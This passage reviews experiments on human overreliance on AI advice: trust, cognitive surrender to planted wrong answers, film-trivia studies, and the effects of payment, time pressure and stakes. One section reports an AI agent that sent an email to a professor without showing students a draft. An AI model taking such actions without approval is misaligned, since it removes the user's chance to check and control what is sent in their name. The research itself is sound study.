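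In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz says the results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but notes that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military. To test whether training has this effect, researchers would need to give an AI course to a random half of a group and then test everyone with right and wrong advice. The trials with doctors in Pakistan can't answer the question because all of those doctors had received AI training, but they do show that people can still make plenty of errors after 20 hours of it.

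### Liking AI and thinking it accurate

A single score for trust in AI can hide important differences in attitude. The cadets and the public had almost the same average score (0.61 and 0.59), but the cadets were more likely to find AI exciting (net agreement of 79.5%, against 61.6% for the public) and to see many beneficial uses for it. Net agreement is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed. The cadets were also more likely to call AI dangerous, and much less likely to think it more accurate than people (net agreement of −6.9%, against 26.6% for the public).

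People's reliance on AI should depend on whether they believe it is more accurate than a person. Being excited about AI, or disliking the companies that make it, has little to do with whether a particular recommendation is correct.

Earlier research addressed the simpler question of whether people prefer advice from algorithms or from other people, and the results varied between experiments. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave the same numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held for estimates from photographs and forecasts of songs' popularity. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters discounted the algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate. The paper also cites a 1998 study in which people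 agreed more with the same argument about a logic problem when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a human.

In the same year, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a date, than for tasks that seem objective, such as analysing data. When the researchers made a task sound more objective, people became more willing to use an algorithm for it.

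Both papers predate chatbots, which now give advice on the subjective tasks that people once thought algorithms could not do. A more recent meta-analysis, summarised by MIT Sloan (2025), attributes people's preference for AI or humans to how capable they think AI is at the task and whether they want their case treated as unique. This would explain why many people want a human to diagnose their skin cancer but will let an AI forecast stock prices. However, participants in the University of Auckland study preferred stock-market forecasts from human analysts.

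### Preferring a human adviser but following the AI

People's stated preference for human or AI advice may have little effect once they see the advice. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes three experiments with more than 1,250 people by Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London. Participants first said whether they preferred financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then made investments in which they could win or lose real money. After each preliminary decision, they received advice from either a human or an AI, chosen at random, and could change the amount they invested.

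In all three experiments, the AI's advice changed people's decisions about as much as the human's did. In the one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less than it influenced others.

A poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes what were probably the first two of these experiments. One had 138 participants and 32 rounds of investing, and the other had 578 participants and 26 rounds. This many rounds give a much steadier measure of each person's response to advice than a single decision would.

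The psychologists suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of a particular piece of advice, and set that dislike aside when the advice seems useful. They did not test whether the advice was accurate or profitable, so the experiments can't show whether people were right to follow it. The experiments do show that disliking AI does little to stop people from being influenced by it. Trust still matters in some cases, since some experiments with deliberately wrong answers find that people who trust AI more follow those answers more often.

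*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found an even wider gap between preference and behaviour. In its three paid experiments, a total of 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The paper attributes this to people being unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) similarly reports that people felt more positive about an AI's ethical advice once they saw how good it could be.

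Attitudes may therefore matter most when people decide whether to consult an AI. In Colombatto and colleagues' planning study, confidence in the AI strongly predicted whether people asked for its advice. Musso and Kappes removed that choice by giving everyone an adviser. Outside the laboratory, people who distrust AI may avoid its influence by never opening a chatbot. But many people now see AI answers they didn't ask for, such as those at the top of search results, and disliking AI protects them less from the influence of those answers.

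The source of advice sometimes matters even after people have seen the advice. Working with a large European savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* that customers followed investment advice more when a human banker had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. The London findings may therefore not hold everywhere.

A low opinion of AI can even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with what they believed was either a chatbot or another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They probably saw little point in trying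 to change its mind, since many participants in pilot studies had described AI as unable to hold a real opinion or as having a fixed one. Arguing less also gave them less chance to find out what was wrong with its case.

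## Experiments that deliberately gave people wrong advice

If people do badly on the questions an AI gets wrong, the AI may have misled them, or the questions may have been hard for people and AI alike. To separate these explanations, researchers randomly choose whether the assistant answers a given question correctly or incorrectly, so that some people get good advice and others get bad advice on the same question. By comparing both groups with people who have no assistant, they can measure how much correct advice helps and how much incorrect advice hurts.

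Researchers used this method before chatbots existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight task, some with a computerised aid that was usually but not always right. People with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and sometimes followed its wrong instructions even though accurate instruments contradicted them.

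### Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted errors in a chatbot that people could open or ignore. Participants solved seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

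The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, built into the survey page. As Shaw explained in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), participants knew they had access to ChatGPT and could use it however they wanted. They did not know that hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one when they asked about the problem they were solving. Both answers came with a short explanation. On any other subject, the chatbot behaved normally.

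The first of three experiments took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. The researchers randomly assigned 238 to have access to the chatbot and 121 to work alone.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot gives right answer | Chatbot gives wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Adopted its answer after opening it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct on all problems, chat opened or not | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

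About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so people who had it were right about 51% of the time overall, only five points more than people working alone. Having the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when its answer was wrong. An ordinary comparison of people with and without the chatbot would have shown only the small overall gain.

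Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves, and called this cognitive surrender. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited job, such as a sum to a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave place both ideas in a larger theory that adds AI as System 3, and argue that its quick, fluent answers can stop people from starting to deliberate.

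This claim is about people's thinking, but the experiments mainly recorded what people typed. The researchers pooled all three experiments and looked at trials where people had opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. They counted a trial as surrender if the person adopted the wrong answer (73.2%) and as offloading if the person rejected it and answered correctly (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the wrong answer but still got the problem wrong. This scheme counts people as surrendering even if they worked through the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing. It also excludes trials where the chatbot was right, so it misses people who copied a correct answer without reading the question.

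### What the 80% figure includes

The 79.8% applies only to problems on which people opened the chat, which they did about half the time. Across all problems where the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, people opened the chat and adopted that answer about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798).

The 79.8% also includes people who would have been wrong anyway. Participants submitted one answer to each problem, after any conversation with the chatbot, so the experiment didn't record what they thought beforehand. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the one that people tend to reach by themselves. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and opened the chat to check would get the same answer and be counted as having followed wrong advice.

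The group without a chatbot provides a baseline for estimating how often the chatbot actually misled people. If having it available made no difference on problems where people left it closed, the whole loss of 14.3 points came from the 52.8% of problems on which they opened it, a loss of about 27 points on those problems. So for every 100 times people opened the chat and found a wrong answer, they adopted it about 80 times, but they would otherwise have answered correctly in only about 27 of those cases.

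That is still a large effect. People rejected the wrong answer about 20 times in 100, so they were right at most 20 times. Without the chatbot, they would have been right at most 47 times, so they lost more than half of their right answers. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people who disagreed with a wrong AI switched to its answer only 20% of the time. The chatbot's explanations and the choice of tempting wrong answers probably account for some of this difference. Most of Shaw and Nave's participants may also have had no firm answer when they opened the chat.

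The same calculation for correct advice suggests that, without the chatbot, people would have solved about 46% of the problems on which they opened the chat. That is almost exactly the rate of the group working alone, so people don't seem to have opened the chat only for problems they couldn't solve.

### When access to the chatbot helps

If the chatbot is right on a share q of the problems, and people go on behaving as they did in the experiment, then:

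accuracy with access = 71.0q + 31.5(1 − q)

People working alone were right 45.8% of the time. Right answers from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points, and wrong answers lowered it by 14.3. If q is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, access to it raises average accuracy when 25.2q is greater than 14.3(1 − q). This happens when q is above 14.3 / 39.5, or about 36%.

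A person who copied every answer would be exactly as accurate as the chatbot, so they would benefit only if it was right more than 45.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave's participants could benefit from a less accurate chatbot because they rejected some of its wrong answers while accepting nearly all of its right ones.

People would probably behave differently with a different chatbot, though. If it were nearly always right, they may stop checking it, and each wrong answer would then lower their accuracy more. The drop can't exceed 45.8 percentage points, because people would have solved only 45.8% of the problems alone. Even if every wrong answer reduced their accuracy to zero, access to the chatbot would still help on average if it was right more than about 65% of the time.

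With a good chatbot, people would lose accuracy for a different reason, mainly because they often don't open the chat. According to the formula, if the chatbot were right 95% of the time, people who behaved as in the experiment would be right 69% of the time, compared with 95% if they copied every answer. If they opened the chat on every problem and accepted and rejected its answers at the same rates as before, they would be right about 89% of the time.

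In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says a good AI system should help people when it is right without harming them when it is wrong, which is a stricter test than whether it helps on average. This is a useful aim when people can check the answers, but no adviser could meet it when they can't, because people who trust a source enough to take its good advice will also take some of its bad advice.

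### Who followed the wrong answers

People who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and had higher odds of adopting its wrong answers. The odds were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust, which would, for example, raise an adoption rate of 80% to about 93%. However, participants rated their trust after finishing the puzzles. Trust may have led them to accept the answers, but people who noticed nothing wrong with the answers they accepted would also have had more reason to report trust.

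*The Decision to Verify* (2026), which reports a separate experiment on searching for information, found that trust in chatbots helped people when the chatbot's first answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. This would be expected if trust makes people accept more of a chatbot's answers, whether or not they are correct.

By contrast, people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to adopt wrong answers. Shaw and Nave measured it with a two-minute test. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation multiplied the odds of adopting a wrong answer by 0.23, which would lower a rate of 80% to about 48%. This doesn't show that people who do well on such tests are more sceptical of AI, because they can also solve more of the puzzles and so more often have a right answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's.

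In the second experiment, fluid intelligence did not predict how often people followed the chatbot. But that analysis combined right and wrong answers. People who are good at telling them apart would follow more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones, and these differences could cancel out. When Shaw and Nave pooled the experiments and looked only at wrong answers, people with higher fluid intelligence were again more likely to override them correctly.

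The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on it opened the chat less often and were right more often when the chatbot was wrong. Once they had opened the chat, they were not reliably better at rejecting its answers, although the pooled data did show this advantage. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, that people high in need for cognition were best at resisting persuasion by their advisors.

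### Film questions and "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored answers as right or wrong, but people who are unsure can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline. They asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Text on the internet seldom mentions such details, so a language model is likely to invent an answer, and Step 3.5 Flash, the model used in these experiments, nearly always did.

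In Study 1a, 314 people answered the questions, some with a button that sent the question to the AI. People without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with it 6% of the time. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b, with 310 new participants, those who had access to the AI and asked for advice saw one of three answers to the question saved from the first study. In Study 1b, 44% of responses were "I don't know" without the AI and 3% with it.

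Three later studies also counted correct answers, and they tested the effect of paying people for accuracy. The table covers only the participants whose pay did not depend on their answers. In Studies 2 and 3, people could ask for the AI's answer, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically.

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 27.6% | 55.1% | 17.3% |
| Study 2, AI on request | 10.0% | 88.6% | 1.4% |
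| Study 3, no AI | 27.8% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| Study 3, AI on request | 10.5% | 87.8% | 1.7% |
| Study 4, no AI | 27.1% | 38.4% | 34.5% |
| Study 4, AI always shown | 7.2% | 91.6% | 1.2% |

People gave the AI's answers not only when they would otherwise have said "I don't know" but also when they would have answered correctly, so the share of correct answers fell. The effect was about the same whether the advice appeared automatically or on request. Shaw warns in Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that showing people an AI's answer is not the same as letting them consult a live assistant, but the difference seems to have mattered little for these questions.

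The marking accepted vague guesses, which made the fall in correct answers look worse than it was. For Monica's vehicle, a blue Toyota Aygo, the researchers accepted "a car". Someone without the AI could earn the point with that guess, but someone who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" gave a more specific answer that was wrong. Two of the AI's 18 saved answers were correct under this marking. One described the turtle as green and the other described the football team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* as white with blue trim, and the researchers accepted "green" and "white". Someone who copied every answer could therefore expect to get about 11% right, close to what participants with the AI scored.

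"I don't know" is also an imperfect sign of careful judgement, because the researchers counted blank responses and random typing along with people saying they didn't know. Someone who wants to finish a survey that pays 30 pence might leave a question blank without an AI but copy the AI's answer when there is one, since that takes little more effort. Some of the drop in "I don't know" responses may therefore come from people who were never weighing up how much they knew. Small changes in the survey also seem to matter. In Study 2, which asked for a confidence rating after each answer, people without the AI said "I don't know" much less often than in the other studies. The researchers think the rating may have encouraged them to guess.

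Marcoccia and colleagues did not give anyone an AI that was usually right, so they could not separate the effect of having an answer available from the effect of that answer being wrong. This matters a great deal for accuracy, but probably less for how often people said "I don't know", because people who couldn't tell that the answers were wrong had no reason to treat right ones differently.

### Confidence in an answer that came from an AI

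Access to an AI raised people's confidence in their answers in both sets of experiments. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 65.3% without the chatbot and 77.0% with it. About half of that 11.7-point rise was justified, since people with the chatbot were also about five points more accurate overall. The rest increased their overconfidence from about 20 points to about 26.

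People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident at the end. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rated their confidence after each problem, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right. If they had sensed which of its answers were wrong, their confidence should have dropped on those problems. More confident answers were still more likely to be correct.

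The film questions produced a much larger change. In Study 2, people whose pay did not depend on accuracy were right 27.6% of the time without the AI, and their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100, so on average their confidence closely matched their accuracy. With the AI, they were right 10% of the time, and their average confidence was 75.9.

The question was "How confident are you about your answer?", and most people with the AI gave the AI's answer, so these ratings do not show that people thought more highly of their own knowledge. Someone who believed the AI was right about three times in four, and copied it, should have reported about 75. On this reading, the rise in confidence reflects a mistaken belief about the AI, which is different from the inflated self-confidence that makes people reject good advice. Colombatto and colleagues asked about people's confidence in their own planning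 and found that AI advice did not raise it on average.

### Was it unreasonable to follow the advice?

Shaw and Nave accept that surrendering to AI can be sensible, and Nave told The Capitol Forum that if the AI is right, as it often is, "it makes sense to surrender to it". Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their own results can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because their AI was nearly always wrong.

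The participants had no way to know how bad the AI was, so that argument doesn't work. The researchers did not show them the model's name, and stronger models are good at these questions. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same questions. All three failed the one about Monica's vehicle but answered most of the others correctly. Participants who had asked a current chatbot about films before would have had good reason to expect a right answer. Without payment, they also lost no more by answering wrongly than by saying "I don't know", so even a doubtful answer was worth a try. Judged by whether they had good reason to follow the advice, most of these participants did little wrong.

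The reasoning puzzles are better evidence of carelessness because people could check the answers. Adding up the prices of the bat and the ball takes a few seconds and exposes the mistake. People who skipped that check missed an easy chance to catch it, however highly they thought of ChatGPT.

Even so, participants had some excuse for following the wrong answers. ChatGPT normally handles short arithmetic puzzles well, and some participants may have assumed that the researchers vouched for it because they supplied it as part of the task. To test how much this assumption matters, researchers could tell a random half of participants that the assistant makes mistakes on some of the problems. If that half followed far fewer wrong answers than the other half, the high rates in these experiments would partly reflect trust in the researchers.

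However, people outside the laboratory make a similar assumption. They may suppose that if an AI assistant were often wrong, a company would not put its answers at the top of search results, and an employer would not install it on every computer. Experiments with planted errors therefore show more about what happens when a product that people have reason to trust fails without warning than about how people treat an assistant whose failings they already know.

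### From puzzles and trivia to other tasks

Shaw and Nave's main result appeared again in their later experiments. Among participants with no time limit or bonus for accuracy, those who opened the chat adopted about 75% of its wrong answers in the second experiment and 80% in the third. These experiments recruited most or all of their participants online, so the result doesn't depend on a university laboratory setting. However, they used the same kind of puzzle and the same planted mistakes as the first.

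Jones and colleagues provide a more independent check. Before receiving any advice, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered again. In most of the experiments, the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants received no feedback, a consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time. The questions were chosen to be difficult, and students in a pilot study got only 47% of them right, so many participants had little knowledge to help them resist wrong advice.

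Puzzles and film trivia differ from most of what people ask chatbots, and the wrong answers in these experiments were unusually hard to reject. Shaw and Nave used the mistakes that people find most tempting, and Marcoccia and colleagues asked about details that hardly anyone remembers. People might notice more errors in a plan for their own business or a summary of a meeting they attended. But the doctors in Pakistan also did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors, despite their medical training and the cases' resemblance to their work.

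How often the assistant is wrong may matter as much as the subject. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time and Marcoccia and colleagues' was nearly always wrong, while the assistants people now use are right on most everyday questions. Someone who has had a hundred good answers in a row has less reason to check the next one than someone trying an unfamiliar chatbot in an experiment. In ordinary use, people could therefore accept a larger share of the wrong answers they see, even though they would see them much less often.

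*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) argues that cognitive surrender is already visible outside the laboratory. It attributes a decline in students' retention of mathematics to their use of generative AI, and describes the decline as surrender "operating at population scale". But students who let an AI do their reasoning would be expected to learn less even if every answer they copied was correct, so the decline doesn't measure how often people accept an AI's mistakes.

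## Stakes, payment and time pressure

Most people who copied wrong answers in the planted-error experiments lost nothing by doing so. They might have been more careful if a mistake had cost them money, embarrassed them or harmed their health. Many people say they would be more careful in such cases, but what people say about trust only partly predicts what they do.

### Which tasks people say they would hand to an AI agent

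In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an AI agent that could answer questions, read and write files, and send emails. After each of five tasks, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Stakes, as the researchers classed them | Trust | Wish for approval |
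|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which coursework files to submit | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

When asked in general terms afterwards, the students tended to agree that the agent suited low-stakes tasks better than high-stakes ones (4.05 out of 5). But their ratings of the tasks didn't follow that pattern: their wish for approval was weakest for the task with the highest stakes, and only the email differed clearly from the rest.

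Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and other people will see it, though they acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of these features from the other ways the email task differed from the rest. They also classed the submission check as irreversible, but the agent submitted nothing, so students could still look at the files before handing them in. All 20 students objected that the agent sent the email without showing them a draft. The students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks (3.70 out of 5, against at least 4.30 for the others), so some of the lost trust may be due to poorer work.

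The sample was small, the students were technically skilled, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, with invented documents and a test email account. The ratings suggest that people distinguish between advice they can ignore and an action they can't undo. The ratings don't show whether the students would have noticed a mistake in the email if the agent had asked them to approve it.

### Why the price of an error should matter

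Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when a rational person would accept an AI's answer instead of doing the task. The person earns a reward for a right answer, pays a penalty for a wrong one, and finds the work itself a cost. They should accept the AI's answer if:

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort / (reward + penalty)

Suppose someone would be right 80% of the time alone and the AI is right 70% of the time. Working out an answer takes effort that they would pay 3 cents to avoid. If a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one costs 10 cents, the difference between them is 20 cents, so avoiding the effort is worth 3/20, or 15 percentage points of accuracy. They should accept any AI that is right at least 65% of the time, including this one, even though they would be right more often alone. If the reward and penalty are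 each $1, avoiding the effort is worth only 1.5 points, and they should do the work themselves.

Higher stakes should therefore reduce overreliance that comes from saving effort, but they can't correct a mistaken belief about the AI. Someone who wrongly thinks that an AI is right 95% of the time, and expects to be right 80% of the time alone, should accept its answer whatever the stakes. Time pressure should increase overreliance, because it leaves people less time to check the AI's answer.

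### Ten cents for a right answer

Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of paying for accuracy in three of their experiments, which used film questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. Half the participants, chosen at random, gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The sums were small, but six right answers would have more than doubled a participant's basic fee of 30 pence. Each cell below gives the result without payment for accuracy, then with it.

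| | Requests for advice, out of 6 | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | – | 28%, then 33% | 17%, then 21% |
| Study 2, AI on request | 5.44, then 4.93 | 10%, then 17% | 1%, then 2% |
| Study 3, no AI | – | 28%, then 27% | 32%, then 41% |
| Study 3, AI on request | 5.27, then 4.53 | 11%, then 16% | 2%, then 8% |
| Study 4, no AI | – | 27%, then 27% | 35%, then 39% |
| Study 4, AI always shown | – | 7%, then 14% | 1%, then 7% |

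Payment made people with the AI more careful, but they still did much worse than people without it. In Study 3, paid participants with the AI gave a wrong answer about 76% of the time. Under the payment rule, they would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without the AI.

The researchers preregistered the prediction that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that having the AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three studies. In Study 2, payment had no significant effect on how often people said "I don't know", with or without the AI. The researchers suspected that participants had forgotten about the money, which the instructions mentioned only once, so in Studies 3 and 4 they repeated the payment rule with every question. In Study 3, payment raised the rate of "I don't know" answers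 by 6 percentage points with the AI and by 9 without it, too similar to count as a difference. The increase was proportionally larger with the AI, where the rate quadrupled.

The confidence ratings in Study 2 help explain why so few people declined to answer. Among people with the AI, payment hardly lowered confidence, which still averaged 73.5 out of 100. People gained as much for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above one half. Someone who believed they had a 73.5% chance of being right would expect to gain about 5 cents by answering. The payment gave people no information that could have corrected this belief.

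Payment also didn't improve people's knowledge of films, at least in Studies 3 and 4, where it made no difference to accuracy without the AI. It must have helped people with the AI by making them copy fewer of its answers. In Study 3, part of the gain came from people consulting the AI less often. If those who didn't consult it did as well as people who had no AI, this would explain about two of the roughly five points gained. The rest would come from people who saw the AI's answer and rejected it.

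Study 4 supports this explanation. The advice appeared beside every question whether or not participants wanted it, yet payment still doubled the share of correct answers. (According to one sentence in the paper, payment helped only when there was no AI, but the paper's figures show the reverse.) People can therefore become more careful with advice they did not ask for, such as an AI summary above search results, although participants still answered about four in five questions wrong.

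These experiments can't show that payment helps people tell good advice from bad. When an AI is nearly always wrong, anything that makes people use it less will raise their accuracy, but using it less could lower their accuracy if the AI were reliable.

### Payment combined with feedback

Shaw and Nave tested the effect of payment with a chatbot that was sometimes right. In their third experiment, 450 people worked on reasoning puzzles online, and 238 of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. These participants also learned after each puzzle whether their answer was correct. The control group received neither payment for accuracy nor feedback.

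| | Control | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a right answer after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected a wrong answer after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct, chatbot set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct, chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct on a puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Participants rejected more wrong answers and followed slightly more right ones, so they did not simply become more suspicious. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong answers grew from about 8 percentage points to about 35. But they still followed wrong answers more often than they rejected them.

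The last row of the table makes the result look less like a change in how people treat an AI. Payment and feedback raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points on the one puzzle that each person attempted without the chatbot. Someone who works harder on a puzzle is more likely to find the right answer, and can then see that the chatbot's answer is wrong. Compared with having no chatbot, wrong answers from the chatbot reduced accuracy by about the same proportion in both groups (28% in the control group and 29% with payment and feedback). This comparison is rough because the baseline is only one puzzle per person.

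The experiment also can't separate the effects of payment and feedback, because everyone who received one received the other. Payment gives people a reason to check an answer. Feedback shows people who copied a wrong answer from ChatGPT that it makes mistakes, which would make them warier on the next puzzle even without payment. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups that received payment, feedback, both or neither. The film experiments suggest that payment has some effect by itself, but their task was too different to show how much of the change here came from payment.

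### A bonus for working alone

An employer worried about overreliance might pay people to do without the AI. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 online participants, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, participants saw the AI's answer and could either accept it or click to solve the task themselves. The maximum pay was the same in all three groups:

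- The baseline group earned 6 pence for every right answer.
- The fixed-bonus group earned 3 pence for a right answer, plus 3 pence if they had chosen to solve it themselves.
- The targeted-bonus group earned 3 pence for a right answer, plus 6 pence for solving it themselves when the AI had low confidence.

| | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
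| Accepted it on photographs where the AI was better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Clicked "solve", then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Final answers correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people clicked to accept the AI's answer, including when accepting it was the better choice. But some people clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus, and several described doing this in their comments. Some of the answers that matched the AI's must have been people's own, because a person who can identify a photograph will often agree with the AI.

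Accuracy hardly changed. The paper reports the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, but with an effect size of 0.09 standard deviations. A difference that small between two groups of 60 people could easily arise by chance, and the test seems to have treated its statistical weights as extra participants. The fall in acceptance is far too large to dismiss for these reasons. The experiment shows that payment can greatly change a measure of reliance without improving people's decisions.

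### Thirty seconds per puzzle

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and let another 257 take as long as they wanted. People with the time limit opened the chatbot slightly less often, on 49.9% of puzzles compared with 53.9%, although the researchers had expected them to rely on it more. Typing a question and reading the reply take up much of the 30 seconds, so an assistant that displays its answer automatically might produce a different result.

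The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it. Its effect on how selectively people followed advice is less clear. After opening the chat, people followed right answers 80.3% of the time without a limit and 67.4% with one. For wrong answers, the rates were 74.6% and 72.3%. With the limit, people followed wrong answers at least as often as right ones, but the change in selectivity was not statistically significant (p = 0.102). The estimate is consistent with either a large loss of selectivity or none. Some people may also have read a right answer but run out of time to enter it.

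Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of all three experiments also suggests that time pressure matters. When people with a time limit opened the chat and found a wrong answer, they rejected it and solved the puzzle 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than other participants. They rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 13.8% of the time, about 8 points more often. Doubting a wrong answer helped little if they had no time to find the right one. Time pressure also raised the odds that people would adopt a wrong answer rather than correct it, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.044).

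The researchers also conclude that a chatbot that gives correct answers can protect people from the effects of time pressure. With the time limit, people who opened the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles on which it was set to be right, while people who opened it once or never solved 34.0% of all their puzzles. But participants chose how much to use it. In the pooled data for all participants, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points both without the chatbot and when the chatbot was right. Correct answers therefore helped people about as much with the time limit as without it, but did not reduce the limit's effect on accuracy.

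### Larger sums

*Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, Introzzi's doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, reports two experiments with larger stakes, one with 44 people and the other with 55. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's answer and then gave a final answer. On some trials a right answer was worth €20 and a wrong one cost €10, while on others the amounts were €1 and 50 cents.

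Higher stakes made people slower but no more accurate. In the first experiment, they spent 4.3 seconds on the final answer when stakes were high and 3.6 seconds when stakes were low. Their weight on advice was 0.42 with high stakes and 0.41 with low stakes, and they were right about half the time in both conditions. The second experiment had similar results. When Introzzi combined the two experiments, higher stakes brought people's use of advice slightly closer to an ideal reasoner's, from 0.67 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 is ideal.

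The adviser's skill mattered far more. People knew how accurate each adviser was. In the first experiment, they gave advice a weight of 0.35 when the adviser was about as good as they were and 0.49 when the adviser was better.

The real stakes were much smaller than the amounts on the screen. Introzzi paid people their average result over all the high-stakes trials, added the average from the low-stakes trials, and capped total pay at €25. In the second experiment, which had 78 high-stakes trials, getting one right instead of wrong changed a person's pay by about 38 cents. Participants may have understood this and treated the €20 as a much smaller stake.

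Extra effort also could not help much on this task, because the dots disappeared after half a second. Holstein and colleagues cite research on paid online work which found that bonuses improve quality only on tasks where more effort produces better results. This would explain why payment and feedback helped so much with reasoning puzzles, which people can solve if they keep trying.

### Accountability and real harm

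People at work often have to justify their decisions to a manager, a client or a court. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick from 2000, two decades before chatbots, which found that people overrelied less on an automated aid when they were accountable for accuracy. Shaw and Nave list accountability among the influences on cognitive surrender that researchers still need to test. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is unknown whether larger sums or a threat to people's reputation would have more effect than the 10 cents in their own study.

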